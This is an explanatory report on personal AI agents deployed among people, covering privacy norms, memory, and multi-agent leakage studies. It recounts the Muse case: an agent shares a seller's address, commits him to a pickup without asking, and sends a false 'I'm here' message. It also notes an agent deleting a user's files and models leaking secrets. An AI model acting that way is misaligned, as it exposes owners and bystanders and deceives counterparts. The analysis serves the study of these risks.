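# Deploying multi-agent systems among people: privacy, security and manipulation

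## People as participants in systems of learning agents

An agent is software that chooses and takes actions over several steps towards a goal. A multi-agent system is a setting where several decision-makers affect one another's outcomes. For decades, most research on such systems dealt with software players in games and simulators, where a failed run wasted only computing time. Agents now also answer people's messages, haggle over prices, book tables and steer vehicles. The people they meet are decision-makers in the same system, whether or not they chose to be. This raises problems that do not arise with simulated players. Agents hold personal data and pass it on, they learn from how people behave, strangers try to give them orders, and some training methods reward them for changing what people think or do.

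Most personal agents run on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Sataua (2026) explains in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* that, unlike a chatbot, an agent runs the model in a loop, so it can take the next step while its user isn't watching. It reads a message, chooses an action such as sending a reply, reads the result and repeats the process. Other agents, including some that control robots and vehicles, are trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward.

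### The keyboard sale

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. The journalist Katie Paul reported at the launch that Muse can access a user's email, calendar, payment, health, shopping and smart home apps, and that users choose which to connect. Late that month Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings, including one for a computer keyboard.

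Robb wanted Muse to handle buyers' inquiries. He entered his building's address as the pickup location and set Marketplace messages to "Allow Always" so that Muse could reply without asking him each time. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), he expected Muse to ask again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit.

Muse did not ask again. It accepted a price that Robb later called "lowball", gave the buyer the address when he asked for it, and agreed to a pickup. According to *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026), the buyer reached the building at around 9:15 in the evening and sent several messages. At 9:27, Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

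Robb learned of this late that night from Muse, which had already apologized to the buyer from Robb's account and offered to try another day. He told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first. The times come from a screenshot of Muse's message to him, so at first Robb got the facts from the same software whose actions were in question. The Guardian later reviewed messages from the exchange and put the buyer's wait at about 20 minutes, which is consistent with those times.

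The cause took longer to establish. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, initially wrote that in similar reports Muse had consistently turned out to have followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb disputed that. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that the screenshots alone could not show whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used ones it already had. Meta's review concluded that Muse had used existing permissions, and Singleton said it found "no breach of privacy controls". After going through the activity with Meta, Robb said he learned that the standing permission covered a reply template containing his address. According to EconoTimes, Robb also said that Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer.

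The two sides mostly agree about the events but disagree about what a person consents to by clicking "Allow Always". Arntz (2026), in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, describes the general risk that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or commit someone to a meeting in person. The 9:27 message is a separate failure, because it was false and the permission setting governs only whether a message may be sent, not whether it is true. Under the contextual integrity view of privacy, whether sharing the address was also a breach depends on the norms of the setting in which Robb supplied it.

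### Who is who

An agent's owner is the person or organisation it acts for and takes its authority from. In the keyboard sale, the owner was Robb. The buyer was a counterpart, a person who deals with an agent that acts for someone else (some papers say "non-owner"). Meta was the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent into use and sets its permissions. Robb helped set the permissions by clicking an option in a prompt, but Meta had already decided what the choice would cover and how the prompt would describe it.

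An overseer is a person whose task is to review, approve or stop an agent's actions. Robb was also the overseer here, and by choosing "Allow Always" he gave up most of that task in advance. Meta had a reason for offering this option, which its executives gave at the launch: people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). The same article says that permissions can be limited to one task, service, transaction or period of time, but Robb's covered every reply on Marketplace.

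A bystander is someone who has no dealings with an agent but whose data or interests it affects. Anyone else living at Robb's address would have been one. More commonly, bystanders are affected through stored data. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, points out that Muse's memory can hold information about a user's friends, family and contacts. Someone who once emailed a friend about an illness becomes a bystander when the friend connects the mailbox to an agent.

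People often hold several of these roles and move between them. Robb was both owner and overseer. The buyer would also have been an owner if his own agent had bargained for him, and he would be a bystander to a different agent if Robb later let it search Robb's old messages. In a company, the firm is the owner and an employee is the overseer. The overlap matters because protections tend to depend on a person's role. Only owners get a permission screen, so a person who has restricted their own agent can still be exposed as a counterpart or bystander to someone else's.

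Deployers have their own interests in what an agent does. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. Robb was a private seller and the announcement came weeks after his sale, so the fee does not explain his low price. But the fee means that in some future sales the owner, the counterpart and the deployer will each want something different from the same conversation.

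### Three ways an agent learns

A learning agent is one whose later behaviour depends on earlier interactions. This can happen in three ways, which differ considerably in how long the effect lasts and who can reverse it.

Retraining is the slowest and most lasting form of learning. The developer collects logs of past interactions and uses them to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The change then reaches every user of the new version and persists for as long as that version, or any model built from it, stays in service. Only the developer can undo it, by returning to an earlier version or retraining without the data in question. Removing one person's contribution from finished weights is hard, so an individual's influence comes mostly before training. Paul reported that people can opt out of having their interactions with Muse used to train Meta's models. In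 a sale, though, the counterpart types half of the log and may not know that this choice exists.

Stored memory, by contrast, consists of notes or files that the agent saves outside the model and looks up later, perhaps months later. They last until someone deletes them, which both the owner and the deployer can usually do. Cutting off the agent's access to the original source does not delete what it has already copied. Sataua gives the example of dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. A user can turn off memory sharing between dots and ChatGPT, but that does not automatically delete what the agent received earlier, so the user has to send OpenAI a deletion request. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history in under a second, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen.

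The third route is the model's context, the text it is given when it produces its next action, made up of instructions, the conversation so far and any documents it has opened. If Robb had written that he would take no less than $60, Muse could have turned down $50 for the rest of that conversation with no change to its weights. The effect ends with the conversation or task, or earlier if the text grows too long and the software drops or condenses the older parts. The owner can also remove it by starting afresh. Messages from counterparts, such as the buyer, enter the context too, so people with no authority over an agent can try to instruct it.

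Information also moves from one route to another. Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking. If that instruction was only in the context, it lapsed when the conversation ended. If Muse saved it to memory, it applies until someone deletes it. If Meta were to retrain on complaints like his, later versions might ask first for everyone, including owners who would rather they didn't. This also makes it harder to get an agent to forget something, because clearing one store leaves the copies in the others.

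### The formal picture

The standard mathematical model for such situations is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The version below adds that each player sees only part of the situation. It consists of:

- players 1, …, n, some of whom are human;
- a set S of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment;
- for each player i, a set Aᵢ of possible actions;
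- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), the probability that state s′ follows state s when the players take actions a₁, …, aₙ;
- for each player, an observation rule Oᵢ(oᵢ | s), the probability of observing oᵢ in state s;
- for each player, a reward Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), a number for how good the step was for that player.

At each step, every player receives an observation and chooses an action by its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), where the history hᵢ is everything the player has observed and done so far. The state then changes according to P. Each player tries to maximize its expected total reward, E[Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ]. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

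The players in the keyboard sale were two people, Robb and the buyer, and one agent, Muse. The state included the agreed price and the locations of the buyer and Robb. Permissions limited the agent's action set. When every message required a permission prompt, Muse could reply only after Robb had acted, and "Allow Always" removed that condition. Meta made no moves during the evening, but it had designed Muse and set the limits.

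Muse's limited observations explain a good part of the 9:27 message. Suppose nothing Muse observed depended on whether Robb was at home. Then its history was the same in both cases, so any policy would have sent the same reply in both, or drawn it from the same probability distribution. If Robb was at home with probability q, the reply "I'm here" was false with probability 1 − q, however capable the model was. But a better model could have asked Robb, or sent the buyer a reply that made no claim about where Robb was.

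### What changes when a player is human

Researchers write every reward function in a simulator, but nobody has written Robb's, and he probably couldn't have written it himself. He cared about the price, the time he would save, who had his address and, as it turned out, whether a stranger would be standing outside at night. An agent has to work with an approximation based on its training and a few instructions. Suppose a sale at price p is worth p − c to the owner, where c is the amount he would pay to avoid an unplanned visit. An agent that counts only p will accept every offer above its minimum price, including those where c is larger than p, and its score will not show the mistake.

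People also learn, and so their behaviour shifts. From Muse's side the buyer is part of the environment. With Robb left out for simplicity, the chance that Muse's action a leads from state s to state s′ is

P̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_B(b | h_B) · P(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over the buyer's possible actions b, and π_B and h_B are the buyer's policy and history. The rule P can stay exactly as it was while P̃ moves, because the buyer acts differently after some experience with agents. Buyers who discover that an agent accepts low offers will presumably open lower. The autumn already brought some adjustments of this kind. Robb changed his instructions. Sood mentions an X user who deleted Muse after reading his story, and Constantin notes that Amazon had blocked Muse from shopping on its site. Data from September describe people and companies that had barely met the thing.

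A model can already include a person's learning, since a policy maps whole histories to actions and can stay fixed while the history grows. But this makes the agent's task harder, because it has to estimate how people respond to every possible past from few samples. A program can play a simulated game millions of times, while Robb had one keyboard to sell. If one pickup in 1,000 goes badly wrong, a tester needs about 3,000 pickups for a 95% chance of seeing even one such case, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is roughly 0.05. Each of those pickups sends a real person to someone's door. A deployer can get more samples by pooling data from many users, but the agent then learns what the average seller tolerates, which may differ from what Robb tolerates.

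A simulator also lets the researcher reset the game after a mistake. Muse could apologise and propose another evening, but it could not give the buyer his time back or make him forget the address. Sataua reports that Robb and the buyer made amends, and they did so largely on their own. Axios also cites Summer Yue, a Meta employee, who described on X how an agent built on the open-source software OpenClaw deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. Reinforcement learning relies on trial and error, which is suitable only when errors are tolerable. When agents learn among people, their errors may harm somebody who never agreed to the trial.

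The last difference is that people have rights over records about them, whereas in a stochastic game a player's history only grows and no other player can alter it. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the agent's arrival in the European Union in December. Data protection law there lets people, including bystanders, ask a company for the personal data it holds on them and, within limits, have the data corrected or erased. One player can thus require another to delete part of its history. Deletion is workable for a file in memory, but much less so for information already trained into the model's weights.

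### Online, at work and on the street

Personal agents online deal mostly with strangers and businesses. Muse can use a browser, fill out forms and negotiate, and it keeps working after its owner closes the app. The other party often sees only a familiar-looking account, as Robb's buyer did. A person may also be doing some of the agent's work, since Meta has been testing human callers behind Muse, according to Constantin.

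Workplace agents operate among people who know one another. Users can add dots to Slack and Microsoft Teams, and Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026) introduced a version of Muse that works in the background for small businesses. The employer decides whether to bring in an agent. Employees are counterparts when they write to it and bystanders when it reads a thread they contributed to, and it is often unclear which of them may give it orders.

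Vehicles and robots interact with whoever happens to be nearby. A pedestrian at a crossing has no account and has seen no permission prompt. The car has to act within a fraction of a second, so nobody can approve each action, and an overseer can only set limits beforehand or step in when something looks wrong. Pedestrians also learn, and if they notice that driverless cars always yield, some will step out sooner. A car trained on last year's crossings will then meet people who behave differently.

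### How many people use personal agents

Meta has published more figures than its rivals. On 21 October 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). That took a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The number of accounts is a weak measure of use, because it counts people who signed up out of curiosity the same as people who gave Muse access to their mailbox. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* gives a better measure, based on internal data. A few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, and more than 4 million used it in some way.

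Zuckerberg also said that about 25% of the people who had set up Muse now used it daily, as Сизов (2026) reported in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. Popular uses included shopping, email and calendars. With 10 million accounts, that is around 2.5 million people a day, so even a failure that affects one in a million of them each day would happen two or three times a day. Meta is building capacity to serve more than a billion people within a few years.

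Those figures are counts of owners. Nobody publishes a count of counterparts, and there are far more possible bystanders than owners or counterparts. According to Krištopaitytė, data from 3.9 billion Meta users could feed Muse's memory of friends, family and contacts.

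## When an agent's disclosure breaches privacy

An agent that sells, books or schedules for someone has to disclose personal data, such as an address to a courier or a date of birth to a clinic. A useful definition of privacy must therefore separate the disclosures that wrong somebody from the many that don't. Researchers who test language-model agents often take their definition from the theory of contextual integrity.

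### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum discussed practices such as closed-circuit television and shopper cards, which trouble people even though they record things done in the open. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she defines an action as preserving privacy when the information flows it generates conform to "legitimate contextual informational norms", and as violating privacy when they breach those norms. A context is a sphere of social life, such as healthcare or commerce, with its own roles, activities and purposes. An informational norm is a rule, often unwritten, about what information may pass between people in those roles.

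Stating such a norm means filling in five parameters:

- the subject, the person the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes, for example in confidence, for payment or under a warrant.

Judging a flow of information requires all five parameters. Nissenbaum's example is a video camera in a public place, which changes the terms of the flow even though, as its defenders point out, any passer-by could see the same people doing the same things. People can see a passer-by looking at them, but they can't see who is watching through the camera.

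The word "legitimate" is there because an established custom can be bad. Nissenbaum holds that a context's purposes and values define it, which gives people grounds to reject a norm that works against those purposes and values. If clinics customarily sold patients' records, patients would tell their doctors less, which would defeat the clinic's purpose.

### Secrecy, confidentiality, anonymity and consent

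Privacy differs from secrecy, which means that information does not flow at all. Nissenbaum sees no loss of privacy when citizens report their earnings to the tax authority or tenants show building owners their finances. An agent that disclosed nothing could not book a dentist appointment, because booking requires some personal information.

Confidentiality is narrower than privacy. It is one possible transmission principle, and Nissenbaum (2013) describes the domain of such principles as indefinitely large in slides that also list consent, coercion, purchase and sale. Many proper information flows are not confidential, such as a seller telling buyers the asking price. A flow can also be confidential and still improper, as when an employer obtains a worker's medical file and shows it to nobody else.

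Anonymity hides who the subject is, usually by removing a name. This often helps, but a stranger can still find someone using only their home address, and people will soon work out who is meant by "one of our two night nurses is pregnant."

Consent is another transmission principle, though websites and apps tend to treat it as all that privacy requires. Nissenbaum calls their "notice and choice" approach procedural, because it accepts any practice that people have been told about and allowed to refuse. Her own substantive norms permit some flows without consent, such as an ambulance crew telling a hospital what is wrong with an unconscious patient, and can forbid others even when someone has consented. Consent also has to come from the right person, so an agent's owner can't give it on behalf of a friend.

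In a private sale, a seller usually gives out the address after confirming a pickup. Confirmation changes only one parameter, the terms. The subject is still the seller, the sender is the agent, the recipient is the buyer and the information is a home address. Muse sent Robb's address without any confirmation from him, so by this norm it breached his privacy. Meta's finding that the software had stayed within its permissions doesn't change this, because the norm concerns what sellers and buyers expect of each other rather than what software can do.

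Someone could answer that Robb had already confirmed for every buyer by entering the address as the pickup location. The five parameters don't settle that dispute, but they show that it is only about the terms. Anyone else living at the address is also a subject, and hadn't confirmed anything.

### Three harder cases

Suppose a friend emails only an agent's owner, in confidence, about a cancer diagnosis, and the owner later tells the agent to arrange a dinner and let the guests know who can't come. Telling the guests about the diagnosis would breach the friend's privacy, even though the owner allowed the agent to read the mailbox. The message would share the same type of information about the same person as the email, but with a different sender and recipients, and without the confidentiality. The agent may still use the diagnosis without disclosing it, for instance by avoiding a date that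 clashes with treatment, as long as the guests can't work out the reason. It is less clear whether the agent should have read the email at all, since its deployer may now hold a copy that the friend didn't anticipate.

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 270 short stories of this kind, in which one character confides in a second, who then meets a third with a reason to want the information. In one story, a woman knows that a friend secretly survived a rare blood disease, and then meets a frightened man who has just been diagnosed with it. The researchers told the model to consider privacy norms and write what she should say. Crowdworkers given the same choice favoured disclosure by majority in only 9 of the stories. GPT-4 leaked the confiding character's name at least once in ten attempts on 22% of the stories, and ChatGPT did so on 93%.

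The models failed even though they could usually tell whether sharing the secret was acceptable. When asked this directly, ChatGPT answered wrongly in only 4% of the stories. Mireshghallah and colleagues then had it write out its reasoning and sorted the failures. In 51%, ChatGPT acknowledged the need for privacy but revealed the secret anyway, and in 38% it wrongly assumed that the third person already knew. GPT-4 leaked most when disclosure would help someone, which is a problem for personal agents because their purpose is to help.

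The second case concerns a counterpart's secret. A buyer tells a seller's agent that he is offering $60 but would pay $80, and asks it to keep that to itself. If he had told a human representative of the seller, he would expect the seller to hear of it. So the agent may tell its owner, and it should not promise to keep the secret. But the buyer may not know whom the agent works for, or that he is writing to an agent, and so may confide in it with the wrong expectations. An agent can prevent this by telling people early on that its owner can read the conversation.

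If a buyer tells a seller's agent about a disability because someone will have to carry the item downstairs, the seller needs to know, but the next buyer does not. The agent's permission to tell the seller doesn't extend to everyone it deals with later.

In the third case, two employees share one assistant. One asks it to help draft a request for medical leave. A week later, the other asks it why the first one's project is late. The employer's ownership of the assistant doesn't settle who may see the request, since the personnel department may and a colleague may not. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute for the country's industry department, says models are unreliable at tracking who may know what because developers train most of them on conversations with a single user. Refusing to answer can also be a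 disclosure, since "I can't discuss her absence" confirms that there is an absence to discuss. A better reply gives the project's new delivery date without giving a reason for the delay.

### Norms that are disputed or still forming

One objection to contextual integrity is that it depends on norms, and agents are too new to have any. It is unclear whether an agent's memory counts as a recipient or as part of the owner's own notes. People also haven't agreed on whether an agent may tell another agent something it would not tell that agent's owner. Two people who fill in the parameters differently will reach opposite verdicts, so a "breach" that a researcher reports may only be a departure from what the people who labelled the data expected.

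Nissenbaum's concept of a norm is broad enough for a partial reply. Norms can be implicit, differ between cultures and change over time. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) quotes the theory's claim that there are "no arenas of life not governed by norms of information flow". Sales and clinics had such norms long before agents were used in them. One can start from what a human assistant would be allowed to do, find which of the five parameters the agent has changed, and ask whether the change serves the purposes of the sale or the clinic.

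People also agree more than the objection suggests. In 90% of the stories where most of Mireshghallah and colleagues' crowdworkers wanted the secret kept, at least four out of five did. For *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), pairs of experts judged which facts an office task required. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.75 for corporate work to 0.82 for healthcare.

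But these situations are familiar, and the reply is weaker where an agent does something that no human assistant could. Few people have dealt with an assistant that might remember every message for years while a company with its own interests stores the notes. Nissenbaum also concedes that the norms don't cover raw signals such as mouse clicks at all, whatever someone later infers from them, because they appear to have no meaning when a device records them.

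### Where the 40% figure comes from

Reid and colleagues, citing another part of Mireshghallah and colleagues' 2023 study, report that models leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40% when summarizing meetings, even with explicit privacy instructions. The original result is narrower than the citation suggests.

The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 20 meeting transcripts, pairing each of five secrets with each of four pieces of public information. In each transcript, three people discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and make it clear that the colleague must not find out. They also mention something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The colleague and a fifth person then join the meeting. The model has to write a summary for all attendees that includes the public information and leaves out the secret. The results below are averages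 over ten attempts.

| Model | Leaked the secret | Omitted the public information | Made either error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 39% | 10% | 42% |
| ChatGPT | 57% | 27% | 74% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 35% | 73% | 92% |
| Mixtral | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Llama 2 | 21% | 77% | 87% |
| InstructGPT | 9% | 64% | 68% |

The "roughly 40%" rate is for one model, the June 2023 version of GPT-4. InstructGPT leaked far less, but most of its summaries were useless. GPT-4 was also unpredictable. Although it leaked in roughly 40% of attempts on average, 80% of the transcripts produced a leak in at least one of the ten attempts. Telling it to work step by step left the rate at 40%.

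GPT-4's leak rate was lower, 29%, when it had to write a list of action items for the colleague by name. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest this is because a summary for "all attendees" requires the model to work out that the colleague is among them. A shared assistant faces the same problem. The test used 20 artificial transcripts and models from 2023, so it is weak evidence of how often current assistants fail, yet Reid and colleagues' report uses the figure in August 2026 to support a claim about frontier models. The test also involved only one model writing one text, with no second agent.

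### What a second agent adds

Agents usually hand work to each other in natural language, which Reid and colleagues count as a separate cause of leakage. Suppose a coordinating agent writes to a booking agent: "Find Mr Osei a morning slot. He has dialysis in the afternoons and hasn't told his employer." The booking agent needs only the word "morning", but it also receives two other facts. The message doesn't specify who may see them, so all three can end up in a calendar entry that the employer reads. A form with one field for the time of day would have left less room for the other facts. Shared memory has a similar weakness, because a note that one agent saves for one task may be open to every agent that uses the memory later. El Yagoubi and colleagues examined several popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems and found that none filters messages between agents by default.

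They built AgentLeak to measure the effect. It has 1,000 scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, legal work and corporate administration. In a typical scenario the agents can see 29 sensitive items, such as diagnoses or account numbers, and need 3 of them. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did each task once as a single agent and once as a pair made up of a coordinator and a worker. A run counted as a leak if any unneeded item turned up, even in paraphrase. The 4,979 usable pairs of runs gave these rates:

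| Where the item appeared | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between the agents | none exist | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | none exists | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The pair leaked less than the single agent in its final output, the only part that a user normally sees, and the additional exposure was all internal. In 41.7% of runs, an internal channel leaked but the final output was clean. An audit of final outputs would miss about 60% of the runs that leaked anywhere. El Yagoubi and colleagues report 41.7% as the share of violations that such an audit would miss, but they divided by all runs, including those with no leak.

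All five models leaked more in messages than in final outputs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which leaked the least, had rates of 28.1% in messages and 3.3% in final outputs, while GPT-4o had rates of 76.8% and 17.2%. Messages leaked about as often without an attacker (69.3% of runs) as with the strongest kind of attacker (66.3%).

AgentLeak tests for data minimization, the principle that each part of a system should receive only what it needs, so these percentages are not rates of privacy breaches in Nissenbaum's sense. Sending another hospital agent a diagnosis it doesn't need is careless, but it breaches a norm only if that agent, or someone who reads its messages, is not entitled to see it. The percentages also depend on the set-up. In a smaller test on four ready-made frameworks, without attackers, messages leaked in only 28–35% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to attacks,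 which doesn't fit their own finding that attacks had little effect.

Their test of external tools is closer to a test of contextual integrity, because the information goes to a new recipient outside the system. In 100 scenarios per model, the agents passed unfiltered sensitive data to outside services 62% to 86% of the time.

### When the agents have different owners

Both of AgentLeak's agents work for the same organisation, but *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations between agents that represent different people, each with its own store of memories. It used ten invented people, with an average of 147 recorded facts each, and 49 tasks such as negotiating with a landlord or writing to an employer. Pairing every person with the nine others on every task gave 10 × 9 × 49 = 4,410 conversations. For each task, GPT-5 labelled the facts that would be appropriate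 to share from the viewpoint of three kinds of people, from the very private to the unconcerned. The leakage rate is the share of the inappropriate facts that the agents revealed in full at any point in a conversation.

Average rates for the agent that opened the conversation ranged from about 0.9% for Llama 3.1 8B to 4.0% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it replies. These rates aren't directly comparable with AgentLeak's 68.8%, because AgentLeak counts runs with at least one leak, whereas *Loose Lips* counts individual facts. If 100 facts were inappropriate for a task and each had an independent 4% chance of leaking, at least one would leak in about 98% of conversations (1 − 0.96^100 ≈ 0.98). Real facts don't leak independently, so this is only a rough guide to the difference in scale.

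Reid and colleagues warn that tests with a single exchange understate leakage, because models get worse at withholding information over long interactions. Of the three models that Sharma and colleagues tested in both one-turn and six-turn conversations, only one leaked much more in the longer ones. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's leakage rate rose from 1.6% to 4.9%, while the larger Qwen3-8B-Thinking stayed at about 2.4% and Llama 3.1 8B rose only from about 0.6% to 0.8%. One table in the paper shows these rates ten times higher than the text does. Within six-turn conversations, most models leaked fastest in the first two turns.

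The prompt also affected leakage. One version told the agents to consider who was sending the information, who would receive it and for what task, which amounts to applying contextual integrity. According to Sharma and colleagues, it cut leakage by about 61% on average, but among the three models with published breakdowns, leakage fell by 43% in one, fell by 16% in another and rose slightly in the third. A prompt that put completing the task above everything else raised leakage by 39%.

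Qwen models that reason before answering leaked slightly more than their counterparts, 2.2% against 1.8% at the 8B size. Leakage did not consistently increase with model size, as both 4B versions leaked more than the 30B one. The receiving agent's model made little difference, with average leakage between 2.3% and 2.6% across five models. None of those models was trying to extract information, whereas some people have deliberately persuaded agents to hand over emails.

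Sharma and colleagues conclude that capability and leakage are "fundamentally coupled" because the models that shared more of the facts a task required also shared more of those it didn't. But both scores rise when an agent simply says more, so the pattern may partly reflect how much each model says. Their privacy prompt is also evidence against a fixed link, since it reduced average leakage while the share of necessary facts that agents disclosed stayed at about 33%. The seven models were open-weight and of modest size, and stronger models may be better at telling necessary facts from unnecessary ones.

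### Facts that leak only in combination

*Loose Lips* checks disclosures fact by fact, and some secrets escape any check of that kind. Let A and B be independent random bits, each equal to 0 or 1 with probability ½. Let S = A xor B, which is 0 when the two bits are the same and 1 when they differ. There are four equally likely cases:

| A | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
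| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who learns only that A = 0 is left with the first two rows, where S is 0 in one and 1 in the other, so their odds on S are still even. The same is true of someone who learns only B. Anyone who learns both A and B knows S for certain.

Suppose a manager records a decision about one employee's job as "red" or "blue", after tossing a coin to decide which colour means redundancy. One agent tells a colleague the colour, and another tells the same colleague how the coin fell. Together the two messages reveal the decision, but neither reveals anything about it alone, so a filter that checks them separately will pass both. To catch the leak, the filter would need a record of what the colleague had already heard, possibly from an agent with a different owner. In real disclosures, each piece usually narrows the possibilities a little.

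Mutual information, I(X; Y), measures how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y, and it is zero when X reveals nothing about Y. Here I(A; S) = 0 and I(B; S) = 0, but I(A, B; S) = 1 bit, so A and B together reveal S completely.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use the same measure for a chain of N agents. Agent i holds a secret Sᵢ, receives the previous agent's output Oᵢ₋₁ and produces Oᵢ. An outsider sees only the final output, O_N. Suppose each agent keeps the leakage of its own secret within a limit, I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ, the secrets are independent of one another, and earlier secrets reach later agents only through the outputs passed along. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri prove that the total leakage is then bounded:

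I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ Σᵢ 2^(N−i) εᵢ

The weight on each agent's limit doubles with each step back along the chain. With five agents and a limit of 0.1 bits each, the bound is 3.1 bits, although the individual limits add up to only 0.5. The paper calls this an amplification effect and concludes that the earliest agents need the strictest control.

The doubling comes from the way they do the proof, however. With the public inputs held fixed, the same assumptions give a smaller bound. Separate the last agent's secret from the others:

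I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) = I(O_N; S_N) + I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N₋₁ | S_N)

The first term is at most ε_N. In the second, the last agent knows the earlier secrets only through O_N₋₁, and processing a message can't add information about its source. Since S_N is independent of everything earlier in the chain, the second term is at most I(O_N₋₁; S₁, …, S_N₋₁). That is the original quantity for a chain one agent shorter. Repeating the step down to the first agent gives

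I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N.

Total leakage along such a chain is therefore at most the sum of what each agent leaks, which is 0.5 bits for the five agents. The total can still grow with every agent, so a deployer who wants to cap it has to divide that cap among the agents.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also ran chains of two to five small models on medical and financial questions. With one Llama model on the medical set, average estimated leakage rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five, and an attacker's success rate at guessing the secrets rose from 58% to 79%. The average measures how much of its own secret each agent leaks, which the theorem takes as given. It doesn't measure how much reaches the end of the chain, although the researchers take these increases as support for amplification. The secrets in these question sets were also technical items, such as encoded private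 prompts, so the results don't measure how often a patient's details would leak.

Neither bound covers the red and blue case. The colleague sees two messages, whereas the outsider in the theorem sees only the last output, and the secret that matters is a combination of what the two agents hold. Each agent leaks zero information about S, so the sum of their individual leaks is also zero, but the two messages together tell the colleague whether the employee is losing the job.

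## What agents can learn from people's behaviour

Mr Osei's booking agent knew about his dialysis because another agent had mentioned it. An agent that saw only his calendar might have guessed, because the same three afternoons were blocked every week for months. Such a guess is inferred data, which is information about a person that nobody disclosed but someone worked out from behaviour or text. Disclosed data is what people provide themselves, such as an address typed into a form.

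People know roughly what they have disclosed but seldom what an agent has inferred, so they can't correct wrong inferences. However, banning inference would make agents much less useful. An assistant that infers that its owner hates early flights saves her from repeating that preference. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes inference as both central to personalization and a privacy risk.

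### Why hiding a name or a field is not enough

Deleting a field keeps its contents private only if the remaining data carry no information about them. Suppose that one adult in 1,000 is on dialysis, and that 60% of dialysis patients block three fixed afternoons a week in their calendars, compared with one in 2,000 other adults. Among a million adults, about 600 dialysis patients and 500 other people would show this pattern. An agent that sees it in someone's calendar can therefore raise its estimate that the person is on dialysis from 0.1% to about 55%, even if the word "dialysis" has been deleted from every entry.

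Removing names from data doesn't reliably hide people's identities. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) recounts Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population, and another team's finding that four points in place and time identify 95% of people in mobile phone records. Keeping the raw data on people's devices doesn't fully solve the problem either. In federated learning, each device trains a model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model to a central server, but *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that an attacker can sometimes approximately reconstruct the data from those changes.

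### From text to attributes, and to a name

By 2023, researchers had shown that language models could infer personal attributes from people's Reddit posts. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested this on private conversations. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages that a classifier flagged as stating the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to guess each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. On the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Most of the country and gender signal was present in the first 5% of a history.

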